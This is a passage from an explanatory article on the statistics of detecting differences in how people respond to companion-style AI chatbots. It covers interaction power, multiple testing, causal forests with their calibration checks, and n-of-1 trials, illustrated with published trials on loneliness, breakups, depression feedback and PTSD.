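|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| 12,365 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The bottom row assumes that every French participant finished. Even then, the researchers could reliably detect a difference in effect between men and women only if it was as large as the average effect of giving up AI in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The top row uses the sample size of Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They recruited by gender quota to have adequate power for comparing genders, but the effects on men and women would have had to differ by about 0.9 SD for the study to detect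 the difference reliably.

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a study with 80% power to detect an average effect, and calculates its power to detect an interaction, in this case a difference in the effect between men and women. The average effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction is assumed to be half as large and has twice the standard error, so it is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the study will detect it about one time in ten. Any estimate that reaches significance must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so it will exaggerate the true difference at least 2.8 times. A 2023 post with the same title explains the number 16. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many again.

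The multiple depends on the size of the interaction. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if the original study had 100 participants, testing a moderator that removes 70% of the effect takes 800. When a chatbot helps one group and harms another, though, the interaction is larger than the average effect and so easier to detect. Among the invented users, the average effect was zero but the interaction was about 1 SD, which a trial with around 120 people could detect. A fairly small trial can therefore detect a strong reversal between two large groups, provided the researchers named the right groups in advance.

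Researchers can also detect smaller differences without recruiting more people by adjusting for starting loneliness, which removes variation unrelated to the chatbot. If starting and final scores correlate at .73, the correlation Hughes and colleagues cite for scores taken a year apart, the smallest detectable difference in effect between two halves of an 8,000-person sample falls from 0.125 to 0.085 SD.

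Analysts can also keep a numerical moderator as a number instead of splitting it into groups. Fréget and colleagues planned to split people at a loneliness score of 5, the median in their pilot study. That split treats a score of 5 the same as a 9 but differently from a 4. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of how medical researchers handle moderators, advises against such splits because they discard information and the result may depend on the cut-off. If the moderator is normally distributed and the effect changes steadily with it, splitting at the median reduces power as much as losing 36% of the participants.

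Recruiting people who vary widely on the moderator also helps. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* notes that power falls when researchers select participants in a way that narrows the moderator's range. A trial of students who are mostly not lonely therefore provides little evidence on whether the effect depends on starting loneliness.

### Significant in one group but not the other

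A common mistake is to test the chatbot's effect separately in each group, find it significant in one but not the other, and conclude that the groups respond differently. Data Colada lists this among the reasons so many studies seem to find interactions despite having too few participants.

Say a trial includes 7,000 people in couples and 1,000 single people, and the estimated rise in loneliness is 0.08 SD in both groups. That estimate is 3.3 standard errors from zero for the people in couples (p < 0.001) but only 1.3 for the single people (p = 0.2), because their group is smaller. A journalist might then report that chatbots make people in couples lonelier but not single people, although the two estimates are identical.

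The problem remains even when the groups are the same size. If two groups respond in exactly the same way and each has a 50% chance of a significant result, exactly one of them will reach significance in half of all trials. Researchers have to test d, the difference between the two effects. If the effect is 0.10 SD in one group (p = 0.01) and 0.05 SD in the other (p = 0.2), with a standard error of 0.04 in each, the difference is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.057 (p = 0.4), which is no evidence that the groups differ.

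### How the outcome scale can create or hide a difference

Whether two effects differ can also depend on how researchers express them. In this invented example, the chatbot makes more people lonely in both groups.

| Group | Lonely without | Lonely with | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In couples | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Single | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

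The chatbot harms single people more if harm is measured as a difference in loneliness rates, but it harms people in couples more if harm is measured as a ratio of those rates. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds, which here are the number of lonely people for each person who is not lonely. The harm is the same in both groups when measured by odds.

Subtraction is usually the right choice for deciding whom to protect because it gives the number of additional people harmed. The number needed to harm (how many people must be exposed for one more of them to become lonely) is 5 among single people and 10 among those in couples. All three measures give the same direction of effect within each group, though, so they will all show it if the chatbot makes loneliness rarer in one group and more common in the other.

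A scale's limits can also distort comparisons between groups. In the French trial, everyone in the less lonely group starts with a 3 or a 4. Their scores can fall by one point at most but can rise by 5 or 6, whereas someone who starts at 9 cannot score any higher. An effect that was the same for everyone could therefore look more harmful among people who were not lonely at the start. The number of dinners eaten alone is limited to seven a week, so a single person who already eats every dinner alone can't add another. A smaller effect among single people on this outcome would therefore not mean that the conversations did them less harm. Researchers can check for this problem by counting how many people in each group start at either end of the scale, and by looking for the same difference on outcomes that leave more room for change.

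### Twenty-five tests

The French trial has five primary outcomes: life satisfaction, two measures of loneliness, happiness and depression. Testing five moderators on each outcome takes 25 tests. If none of the moderators mattered, each test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result, so the expected number of false positives would be 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. That chance is probably a little lower here because the outcomes are related, but the expected number is still 1.25.

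Twenty-five tests is a minimum, because the plan has five age bands and comparing the youngest with each of the others takes four tests per outcome instead of one. Even with no real interactions, about one test in 50 would give a p-value of 0.02 or lower, like the isolated one for account age in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 25 tests, p would have to be below 0.002, and the smallest detectable difference in effect between two halves of an 8,000-person sample would rise from 0.125 to 0.18 SD.

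Fréget and colleagues planned to use a less wasteful method, the Romano–Wolf procedure. Researchers resample the data many times to see how large the strongest of several results tends to be when there are no real effects. They compare their own strongest result with those from the resamples, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. Resampling preserves the correlations between outcomes, so the correction takes them into account. But Fréget and colleagues planned to correct for the number of outcomes within each of three families, such as well-being, and mentioned no correction for testing five moderators.

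An easier solution is to name one moderator and one outcome as the main test and call everything else exploratory. For companion-style use, the obvious main test is whether loneliness at the start changes the effect of use on later loneliness.

### The breakup chatbot

A smaller trial found no evidence that its planned moderators changed the effect, but two unplanned ones looked promising. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested overit, a chatbot that guides people through one conversation of about 20 minutes. It draws out a painful belief about the breakup and helps the person question it. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to surveys only. A week later, scores on a 16-question scale of breakup distress had fallen by 5.4 points more in the chatbot group, or 0.70 SD among the 171 people who answered. After about a month,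 the advantage was 2.9 points.

None of the preregistered moderators reached significance, including anxious and avoidant attachment, time since the breakup, length of the relationship and contact with the former partner. But overit may still work better for some people than for others. The standard error of the average effect was 1.19 points, so for a difference between two halves of the sample it would be about 2.4 points. The smallest detectable difference would then be about 6.7 points, which is more than the average effect. If overit had lowered distress by 8.7 points in one half and 2.0 in the other, the researchers would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

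The result for starting distress was also not significant (p = 0.10). A 10-point difference in starting distress, about 1 SD, shifted the estimated effect by 1.7 points. The interval runs from a 3.7-point shift in the same direction, about two-thirds of the average effect, to a slight shift in the opposite direction.

Menzel and colleagues then tested sex and age, which they had not planned to test as moderators. The chatbot seemed to help younger people more than older people (p = 0.044) and men much more than women (p = 0.003).

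| Average change in distress | Chatbot | Surveys only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −14.7 | −3.3 | −11.4 |
| Women | −7.4 | −3.8 | −3.6 |

The sex difference is hard to dismiss entirely because it survives a Bonferroni correction for the nine moderators that Menzel and colleagues report, including starting distress, sex and age (0.003 × 9 = 0.027). The age difference does not survive (0.044 × 9 = 0.40). But researchers who choose their tests after the trial could also have tested ethnicity or country, so nine understates the number of chances to find a difference.

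The male groups were also very small. Only 21 men who had used the chatbot answered the follow-up, so a few unusual recoveries among them could account for much of the result. Judging by the p-value, the interval for the sex difference runs from roughly 3 to 13 points. Menzel and colleagues treat the difference as a hypothesis for later studies, but in their abstract they mention it and omit the null results for the planned moderators.

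### A mediator at work

Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The average effects were not significant, but some people reported that the chats had a greater effect on their social lives than others did. The researchers looked for differences between groups and for a mechanism that might explain this variation.

On the first day, before learning their task, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. Those who wanted these more went on to anthropomorphise Replika more, crediting it with human qualities such as feelings and consciousness. People who anthropomorphised it more also reported a larger effect on their social interactions and close relationships. Anthropomorphism is the mediator in this account, because people's view of Replika forms as they use it.

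A mediation analysis estimates the indirect effect by multiplying the coefficients of the two links. The coefficient from desire for company to anthropomorphism was 0.54, and the one from anthropomorphism to reported impact was 0.30. Their product, 0.16, was more than half of the total association of 0.29 between desire for company and reported impact.

Desire for company could also be a moderator, if it mattered more with Replika than with the word games. The total association was 0.29 in the Replika group and 0.19 in the word-game group, but a difference of 0.10 could easily arise by chance in a trial this small. People who wanted company more also tended to report larger social effects from crosswords, so desire for company may just predict strong answers.

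Guingrich and Graziano concluded that anthropomorphism played a mediating role only with the chatbot, because the indirect effect was significant with Replika (0.16) but not with the word games (0.02). This again compares significance levels instead of testing the difference. Based on the published figures, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.09, so p is around 0.1. The link between anthropomorphism and reported impact was equally strong in both conditions (0.30 and 0.31), so people who credited a word puzzle with a mind also said it had affected their social lives.

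No one randomised anthropomorphism either. People who enjoy the chats may both see Replika as more human and credit it with more influence. Anthropomorphism was not significantly associated with scores on the separate social health scale. To test the mechanism, researchers could randomly assign people to more or less humanlike versions of the same chatbot.

Within the trial's Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 people who showed signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health conditions, with the 47 others. The two groups did not differ significantly in the size of the impact they reported (p = 0.40). They say this complicates the concern about vulnerable users, but it is weak evidence because the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.65 SD or more. The measure also ignored whether the impact was good or bad, so the comparison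 would have shown no difference even if Replika had harmed every vulnerable user exactly as much as it helped the others.

### Judging a claimed difference

Medical researchers have developed checklists for judging claims that a treatment works differently in different groups. One, ICEMAN, has five core questions for randomised trials, and *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes its use for cancer drugs. The table applies these questions to the sex difference in the breakup trial and to the French plan.

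| Question | Breakup trial: larger effect in men | French trial: planned moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No, they tested it post hoc | They made no prediction |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Only indirectly, from research on how readily men and women confide | The plan cites none |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p = 0.003 | They planned interaction tests |
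| Did they test few moderators, or correct for the number? | Nine reported, no correction | Five, with no correction mentioned for moderators |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Does not apply | No, they split loneliness at the pilot median and age into bands |

The sex difference does well on only one question, so it justifies running another trial but not offering men and women different chatbots. The French trial has the advantage of naming its moderators in advance, but any difference it found, such as one between people above and below 5 on the loneliness scale, would still need confirmation.

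An older list by Sun and colleagues has ten questions and no total score. According to *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, four of the questions concern the context of the finding. One is whether the difference also appears on related outcomes. For instance, if the French conversations harmed single people more, the difference should appear on both measures of loneliness.

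Comparing groups across studies is riskier than comparing them within one. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Together with the French result, this is only weak evidence that chatbots help older people and harm younger ones, because the two studies also differed in country and in the kind of conversation tested. The New York figure may also be a before-and-after change with no comparison group.

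A better way to combine studies is to pool the participants' individual records and compare older with younger people only within each trial. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* recommends keeping these within-trial comparisons separate from differences between trials. If 8,000 people finished each trial, pooling four trials instead of using one would lower the smallest detectable difference between two halves of the participants from 0.125 to about 0.06 SD, provided the difference was similar in all four. Fréget and colleagues have said they will publish their data without identifying details, so other researchers could include the French participants in a pooled analysis.

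## Searching for differences with causal forests

Researchers can only test for an interaction with a moderator they have already thought of. If a chatbot mainly harms people under 25 who start out lonely and live with their parents, separate tests of age, loneliness and living arrangement could all miss it. A causal forest searches many characteristics and their combinations at once and estimates the CATE, τ(x), for each combination x. Stefan Wager and Susan Athey published the method in 2018, and many researchers run it with the free software package grf. The software gives each person an estimate even when the effect is the same for everyone, so researchers need to check the output carefully.

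### Building the forest

A decision tree sorts people into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether someone lives alone. Those who do might then be split by whether they are under 40, and the others by whether they started out lonely. An ordinary tree uses questions that separate people with different outcomes, so it finds predictors, while a causal tree uses questions that separate people whom AI use affects differently. This is harder because nobody can observe the effect on one person.

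*Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2025) describes how grf deals with this. The software first predicts each person's outcome, m̂(X), from the characteristics recorded beforehand, ignoring who got the chatbot. It also estimates the propensity score, ê(X), which is the probability that the person got the chatbot. In a trial decided by a coin flip, this probability is 0.5 for everybody, so researchers can enter it instead of having the software estimate it.

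Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves two residuals. The outcome residual, Y − m̂(X), is how much better or worse someone did than expected. The treatment residual, T − ê(X), is +0.5 for a person in the chatbot group and −0.5 for a person in the comparison group. Using residuals removes much of the variation unrelated to the chatbot, such as the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely.

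Next, the software looks for the question that best separates people by effect. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, score each possible question by

n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)² × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ their estimated effects. The first part penalises lopsided splits. Here are three candidate questions for the 1,000 invented users of the first section, whose average effect was zero.

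| Question | Group sizes | Effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone? | 500 and 500 | +0.7 and −0.7 | 0.25 × 1.4² = 0.49 |
| Over 70? | 100 and 900 | +1.8 and −0.2 | 0.09 × 2.0² = 0.36 |
| Born before July? | 500 and 500 | +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 |

The software splits people by whether they live alone, although the effects differ more by age. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups and keeps splitting until the final groups, called leaves, are as small as the researchers allow.

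A single tree is unstable, because swapping a few participants could change its first question and everything below it. The forest therefore consists of hundreds or thousands of trees, each grown on a random part of the data. To estimate the effect for someone with characteristics x, the software finds that person's leaf in every tree and sees who else is there. In a leaf of 20 people, each gets a weight of 1/20. Averaging over all the trees gives each participant i a weight αᵢ(x), which is large for people who often land in the same leaf as x. The estimate is

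τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))(Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ))²

This is the slope of a line through the residuals, fitted mainly to people who resemble x. Suppose only four people have any weight and outcomes are scores on the three-question loneliness scale, reversed so that higher scores mean less loneliness.

| Person | Weight | Chatbot? | Score | Predicted score | Outcome residual | Treatment residual |
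|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | Yes | 7 | 6.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | No | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | Yes | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | No | 7 | 7.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The top of the fraction is 0.150 + 0.075 − 0.050 + 0 = 0.175. The bottom is 0.25, because every squared treatment residual is 0.25 and the weights add up to 1. The estimated effect is 0.175/0.25 = +0.7 points. A real forest spreads the weight over many more people.

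### Honesty

A tree that tries hundreds of questions will favour those where chance has made the effects look far apart. If the effects in each leaf are then estimated from the same people, the estimates will be exaggerated. An honest tree avoids this by using one part of its data to choose the questions and another to estimate the effects. Some questions may still be useless, but the estimate in each leaf will be right on average for the people in that leaf.

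The drawback is that each task has less data. Hou and Fernández-Loría illustrate this with a tree that uses only one question, in a population where only one characteristic matters. To apply their illustration to the invented users, take the true effect for people living alone, which is +0.7. If an honest tree uses the right question in 60% of samples and a useless one in the rest, its estimate for them will average 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A tree that uses all its data for both tasks picks the right question more often but overstates the effect when it does.

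Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without honesty on about 7,000 partly simulated datasets in which they knew the true effects. Each forest was trained on data from up to 4,000 people. Honest forests needed up to 27% more data to be equally accurate where effects varied strongly, but about 7% less where effects varied least. Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude that honesty, the default in grf, should be a choice. It remains safer for tests and confidence intervals, which matter most when nobody yet knows whether effects differ.

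### How many people a neighbourhood needs

A causal forest estimate is roughly the result of a small trial among the people who have substantial weight in it, who form its neighbourhood. With n of these people in each arm and outcomes in SD units, the standard error is √(2/n).

| People per arm in the neighbourhood | Standard error (SD) | Half-width of the 95% interval (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
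| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1,600 | 0.035 | 0.07 |

With 100 people per arm in a neighbourhood, the standard error is 0.14 SD, which is larger than the 0.10 SD average effect of giving up AI in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD reliably would take about 1,600 people per arm in a single neighbourhood. If the outcome predictions explain half the variation in final scores, the standard error with 100 people per arm falls to 0.10 SD. The UBC texting trial had about 99 students per arm, so the whole trial was about the size of one such 100-per-arm neighbourhood.

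### Wide histograms and "important" variables

Papers often show a histogram of everyone's estimated effect. Noise alone can make this histogram wide, so a wide one doesn't prove that people respond differently. Suppose a trial of 8,000 people divides into 40 neighbourhoods of 200, and the chatbot has exactly the same effect on everyone. If each neighbourhood's estimate has a standard error of 0.14 SD, the lowest and highest of the 40 estimates will typically lie about 0.3 SD below and above the true effect. If that effect is zero, the chatbot will appear to clearly help some people and harm others.

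In *Application of Causal Forest Model to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Susukida, Amin‐Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) ran causal forests on 12 trials of addiction treatment with 5,760 participants. The estimated effects varied most for a family therapy, with an SD of about 7 percentage points of abstinence around an average effect of −1 point. Yet a formal test showed no sign that the estimates tracked real differences (p = 0.64). A narrow spread of estimates doesn't prove that effects are uniform either, because a forest that averages over large neighbourhoods smooths real differences away.

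Variable importance rankings have a similar weakness. The measure in grf counts how often the trees split on each variable, with more weight on splits near the top. The trees use the best split available even when none is useful, so some variables will always rank highest. A score with many possible cut-offs also has more chances to produce a good-looking split by luck than a yes-or-no item.

### Three checks

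The calibration test asks whether people with higher estimated effects really had larger effects. Each person's estimate must come from trees that did not use that person's data. Writing τ̄ for the average of the estimates, researchers fit

Y − m̂(X) = β₁τ̄(T − ê(X)) + β₂(τ̂(X) − τ̄)(T − ê(X)) + error

If β₁ is 1, the forest's estimate of the average effect is right. The coefficient β₂ shows how well the forest estimates differences in the effect between participants. If the forest estimates +0.3 SD for half the participants and −0.1 SD for the rest, the estimated gap is 0.4 SD. A β₂ of 1 then means the gap is about right, 0.5 means the real gap is nearer 0.2 SD, and 0 means the estimates do not track any real difference. Researchers usually test whether β₂ is significantly above zero.

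None of the nine addiction treatments passed. All nine coefficients were negative, and one was −23 with a t-value of −9.7. That result is more likely an artefact than evidence that the forest ranked people backwards. When a treated person does unusually well, leaving that person out slightly lowers the estimate for similar people. So if effects don't differ, the estimates tend to run opposite to the outcomes. The estimates in that trial also barely varied (SD under 2 percentage points), which inflated the coefficient.

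The second check ranks people. Researchers fit the forest on one part of the data, use it to rank the held-out people by estimated effect, and then compare the chatbot and comparison groups among those at the top. For the top share q of the ranking, the targeting operator characteristic is

TOC(q) = average effect in the top share q − average effect in everyone

If the chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.30 SD in the top fifth and by 0.10 SD overall, TOC(0.2) is 0.20 SD. If the ranking is useless, the curve stays near zero. The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, summarizes the curve in one number, usually the area under it (AUTOC). For the invented users, half of whom have an average effect of +0.7 and half −0.7, a perfect ranking gives an AUTOC of 0.7 × ln 2, or 0.49 points. Unlike a histogram, an AUTOC comes with a standard error and a test against zero. Susukida and colleagues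 also ran this check and found one possible signal, for motivational interviewing, which they warn could be a false positive because they ran so many analyses.

The third tool, the best linear projection, describes differences in terms people can use. It fits a straight line, τ(X) ≈ α + βZ, where Z is a characteristic such as starting loneliness. Fitting the line to the forest's own estimates would make it look far too precise. Instead, the software gives each person a score that is noisy but right on average:

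Γ = τ̂(X) + (T − ê(X))/(ê(X)(1 − ê(X))) × [Y − m̂(X) − (T − ê(X))τ̂(X)]

If we take 0.7 as the estimate for each of the four people in the example, their scores are 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 and 0. The weighted average of these scores is again 0.7, but the scores are not the individual effects. The slope β plays the same role as the interaction coefficient d in the last section, and testing many characteristics produces false positives in the same way.

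### Soldiers under combat stress

Sverdrup and colleagues demonstrate all this on 2,542 US soldiers who served in Afghanistan between 2012 and 2014. They compared 1,000 who reported high combat stress with 1,542 who reported low stress. After deployment, 9.6% of the high-stress group and 2.3% of the low-stress group had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They adjusted for 410 characteristics measured before deployment and found that high stress raised the rate by 6.3 percentage points on average.

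They fitted a forest on 60% of the soldiers and ranked the other 40% by the estimated effect of high stress. In the quarter with the lowest estimates, high stress had almost no effect. In the top fifth, it raised the PTSD rate by about 11 percentage points more than it did on average, with a standard error of about 5. The AUTOC was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.028 (p = 0.02), so the ranking seems to reflect real differences in the effect. But only 132 soldiers in the whole sample had PTSD, so the held-out part contained about 50 cases.

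Sverdrup and colleagues then tried two simpler rankings. One ranked soldiers by their predicted risk of PTSD under high stress, and the other by a total of their symptoms in the 30 days before the survey.

| Ranking | AUTOC |
|---|---|
| Causal forest | 0.063 |
| Predicted risk | 0.065 |
| Total of recent symptoms | 0.068 |

The three were statistically indistinguishable. A symptom total is much easier to explain and to test in another study than a forest built on hundreds of variables. Risk probably worked so well here because PTSD was rare. Soldiers with almost no risk could not be harmed much on average, so those with large effects had to be at high risk. A low score on most loneliness scales doesn't limit harm in this way, so a developer can't assume that the loneliest users are the ones a chatbot harms.

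The best linear projections show how related characteristics can mask each other. When the standardised anxiety score was entered alone, a one-unit rise was associated with an effect 5 points larger (standard error 2), and three other symptom scores gave similar results. With all four in one model, none was significant. The anxiety score and the symptom total correlated at 0.85, so the data could not separate them.

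### Feedback after depression screening

In the German DISCOVER trial, people who screened positive for depression online received tailored feedback, standard feedback or none. Feedback had no average effect on depression six months later. *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening* (Klee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2025) uses causal forests to examine whether feedback nonetheless helped some people and harmed others.

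They had 946 participants, fitted the forests on half and tested them on the other half. Depression was scored from 0 to 27.

| Comparison with no feedback | AUTOC (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard feedback | −0.48 | −1.62 to 0.67 |
| Tailored feedback | 0.06 | −1.21 to 1.33 |
| Either kind | −0.20 | −1.30 to 0.89 |

All three intervals include zero, and the calibration test found that the forests' estimates did not significantly improve on assuming one average effect.

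The forests still produced lists of important variables, including trouble relaxing, age, and how much people believed that treatment could help. In a best linear projection for standard feedback, each extra point on the 10-point scale for that belief was associated with an effect 0.47 points less favourable (p = 0.03). The projection tested four variables, so this could be a false positive. In their abstract, Klee and colleagues mention a potentially harmful role for these beliefs, but given the failed checks, the finding is a hypothesis to test elsewhere.

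Klee and colleagues also err in the opposite direction when they conclude that the characteristics they recorded do not alter the response. Suppose tailored feedback affected one half of the participants differently from the other, and the forest ranked them perfectly. At an AUTOC of 1.33, the top of the interval, the effects in the two halves would differ by 3.8 points, about 1 SD of the starting scores. The trial was too small to rule out even a difference of that size.

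### A mental-health app in Mexico

The closest case to companion-style use is a trial of Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI conversational agent with a mood diary and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) randomly assigned 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress to get the app at once or six months later. Access improved a mental health index by 0.29 SD on average and reduced loneliness by about 0.2 SD. The agent discusses only mental health and steers users to exercises, so these benefits may not carry over to a chatbot designed for company.

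The paper's causal forest estimates of the effect on mental health ranged from 0 to 0.5 SD. The largest were among women who had the worst mental health at the start, especially after two and six months. Angelucci and colleagues say the estimates stayed stable when they changed the baseline characteristics and other settings. But they report neither a calibration test nor a RATE, so the range is hard to interpret. The app may also still have harmed some women even though the range starts at zero, because each estimate is an average over similar women.

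Their ordinary group comparison gives a somewhat different picture.

| Distress at the start | Effect on mental health (SD) |
|---|---|
| Mild | 0.21 |
| Moderate | 0.42 |
| Severe | 0.28 |

In this analysis, women with moderate distress gained most. The evidence is strong that they gained more than women with mild distress (p < 0.001), but weaker that they gained more than women with severe distress (p = 0.04). The forest analysis used a broader index of starting mental health, which may explain some of the disagreement. Together, the two analyses suggest that starting distress matters, but leave open whether the most distressed women benefit most.

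Angelucci and colleagues also used the forest to argue that the benefits did not depend on continued use, because women who spent more time on the app in the first month had almost the same estimated effects as women who spent less. The method partly produces this similarity, because the forest estimates effects from characteristics recorded before use. Two women with the same profile get nearly the same estimate even if one uses the app every night and the other deletes it. Their second randomisation provides better evidence, since three more months of access increased use by 39% without further gains.

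They also found that women with larger estimated gains in sleep had larger estimated gains in mental health. This could happen even if the effects were the same for every woman. If the treated women in one neighbourhood happened to be having a good month, both estimates would be too high there.

### No forest yet for companion chatbots

A search in December 2026 found no causal forest run on a trial of companion-style use. Most of the trials are too small for one. The whole sample in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, for instance, was smaller than a single neighbourhood of 100 people per arm. Despite its title, *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes) is a survey. It sorted 404 regular users of companion chatbots into types, but it included no non-users, so the types cannot show whose loneliness the chatbot changed.

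The French trial by Fréget and colleagues is the obvious candidate because of its size. If 8,000 people finished and researchers held out 40% of them for testing, the fifth with the worst predicted effects would contain 640 people. Researchers could reliably confirm that the effect was worse in this fifth than in the rest only if the difference was at least about 0.25 SD. Dividing the data into several parts and holding out each in turn would lower the detectable difference to about 0.16 SD, because everybody would contribute to the test.

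Causal forests have found differences between people in trials of other kinds of AI use. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. In two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, this made the problem feel 0.8 to 0.9 SD closer than co-writing about something unrelated did. Ashkinaze and colleagues preregistered the forests and their best linear projections. Only one moderator survived correction for multiple comparisons, and it did so in both experiments. This was prior knowledge, as the AI had less effect on people who already knew the topic well. The researchers had also predicted this difference, so they could have looked for it with an ordinary interaction test. The average effect was several times as large as those usually seen for loneliness, which left much more room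 for differences between people.

### When people choose whether to use the chatbot

Researchers can also run a forest on data from people who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and companies have records of far more users than any trial. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), for example, studied people who made this choice themselves, using social media data to compare those who took up AI companions with similar people who did not. A forest can adjust for recorded differences through the propensity score, but it relies on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone uses the chatbot is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. This assumption is called unconfoundedness, and no test on the data can confirm it.

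Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, and a recent breakup raises loneliness by 1 point. Among young people, half of the chatbot users have just been through a breakup, compared with a tenth of the non-users. Among older people, the figure is a tenth in both groups. If the data do not include breakups, the forest will estimate that the chatbot makes young people 0.4 points lonelier and does not affect older people. This false difference would pass both the calibration test and the RATE, even on held-out data, because the held-out people have the same pattern of unrecorded breakups.

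This risk also applies to the soldiers' results. The soldiers reported their combat stress after returning, in the same survey that measured PTSD, so those with PTSD may have remembered their deployment as more stressful.

Adjustment also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of person has some chance of being in either group. Most of the soldiers' propensity scores were between 0.5 and 0.7, well away from 0 and 1. If nearly everyone in a dataset who is 19, single and awake at 3 a.m. uses a companion app, there are almost no similar non-users to compare them with, and the forest's estimate for them will depend on people who are unlike them.

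### Simpler models

A regression with a few planned interactions needs much less data than a forest if the researchers have named the right moderators. It also gives a coefficient that another team can check. In the Mexican trial, one interaction was enough to show that the average benefit was 0.07 SD larger for each SD of worse mental health at the start. But a straight line can't show a peak in the middle like the one among moderately distressed women. A forest can find such peaks, as well as thresholds and combinations that nobody anticipated, if the data are plentiful and the differences large. Hou and Fernández-Loría advise checking whether a forest suits the problem before tuning one, because it may not detect weak differences.

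For companion-style use, it makes sense to test baseline loneliness first, then check whether a forest ranks held-out people better than that measure does. If it doesn't, as with the soldiers' symptom total, the extra variables add little.

Pooling trials helps both methods. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, estimated the CATEs within each of four trials of two antidepressants, then pooled the estimates. They found no strong evidence that the difference between the drugs varied from person to person, except possibly with age. Their method also gives a range for what the CATE might be in a new group of patients. That range can be wider than the interval from any one trial, because people with the same recorded characteristics may respond differently in different places. A developer applying a forest from one trial to its own users would face the same uncertainty,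 but could not estimate its size from that trial alone.

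## Estimating the effect in one person at a time

A causal forest gives two people with the same recorded characteristics the same estimate, even if the chatbot comforts one and isolates the other. To estimate the effect on one person, researchers can run an n-of-1 trial, in which they give that person the chatbot and take it away several times, then compare the periods with and without it. This design suits effects that appear and fade quickly, but only some effects of companion-style use do.

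### How an n-of-1 trial works

Suppose someone who chats with an AI most evenings wants to know whether it makes them lonelier. They divide eight weeks into four pairs. In each pair, they use the chatbot one week and not the other, and they flip a coin to decide which comes first. They rate their loneliness every evening and average the ratings for each week. For each pair, they subtract the average for the week without the chatbot from the average for the week with it. The mean of the four differences is the estimated effect for this person.

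The coin flips protect against trends. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* warns that a trend or cycle unrelated to the treatment can lead to wrong conclusions. If loneliness is falling by 0.1 SD a week because spring has arrived, and the chatbot week always comes first, the chatbot will seem to raise loneliness by 0.1 SD. If the order is random, the trend is equally likely to favour either condition.

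Repeating each condition makes it less likely that a coincidence will be mistaken for an effect. *Clinical Usefulness of Bright White Light Therapy for Depressive Symptoms* reports n-of-1 trials with eight cancer survivors, who alternated between a bright white light and a dim red one. With the bright light, two had significantly fewer depressive symptoms, one had more, and five showed no significant difference. One patient had mild headaches on eight days of the first three-week period with the bright light, but reported none in the second. If the patient had tried each light for only one period, they might have blamed the bright light for the headaches.

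This design estimates the average of one person's effects over several weeks, assuming that the weeks are comparable and that one week's treatment does not affect the next week's score. It still doesn't reveal the individual effect defined in the first section, because a person can't live the same week under both conditions.

### Four pairs of weeks

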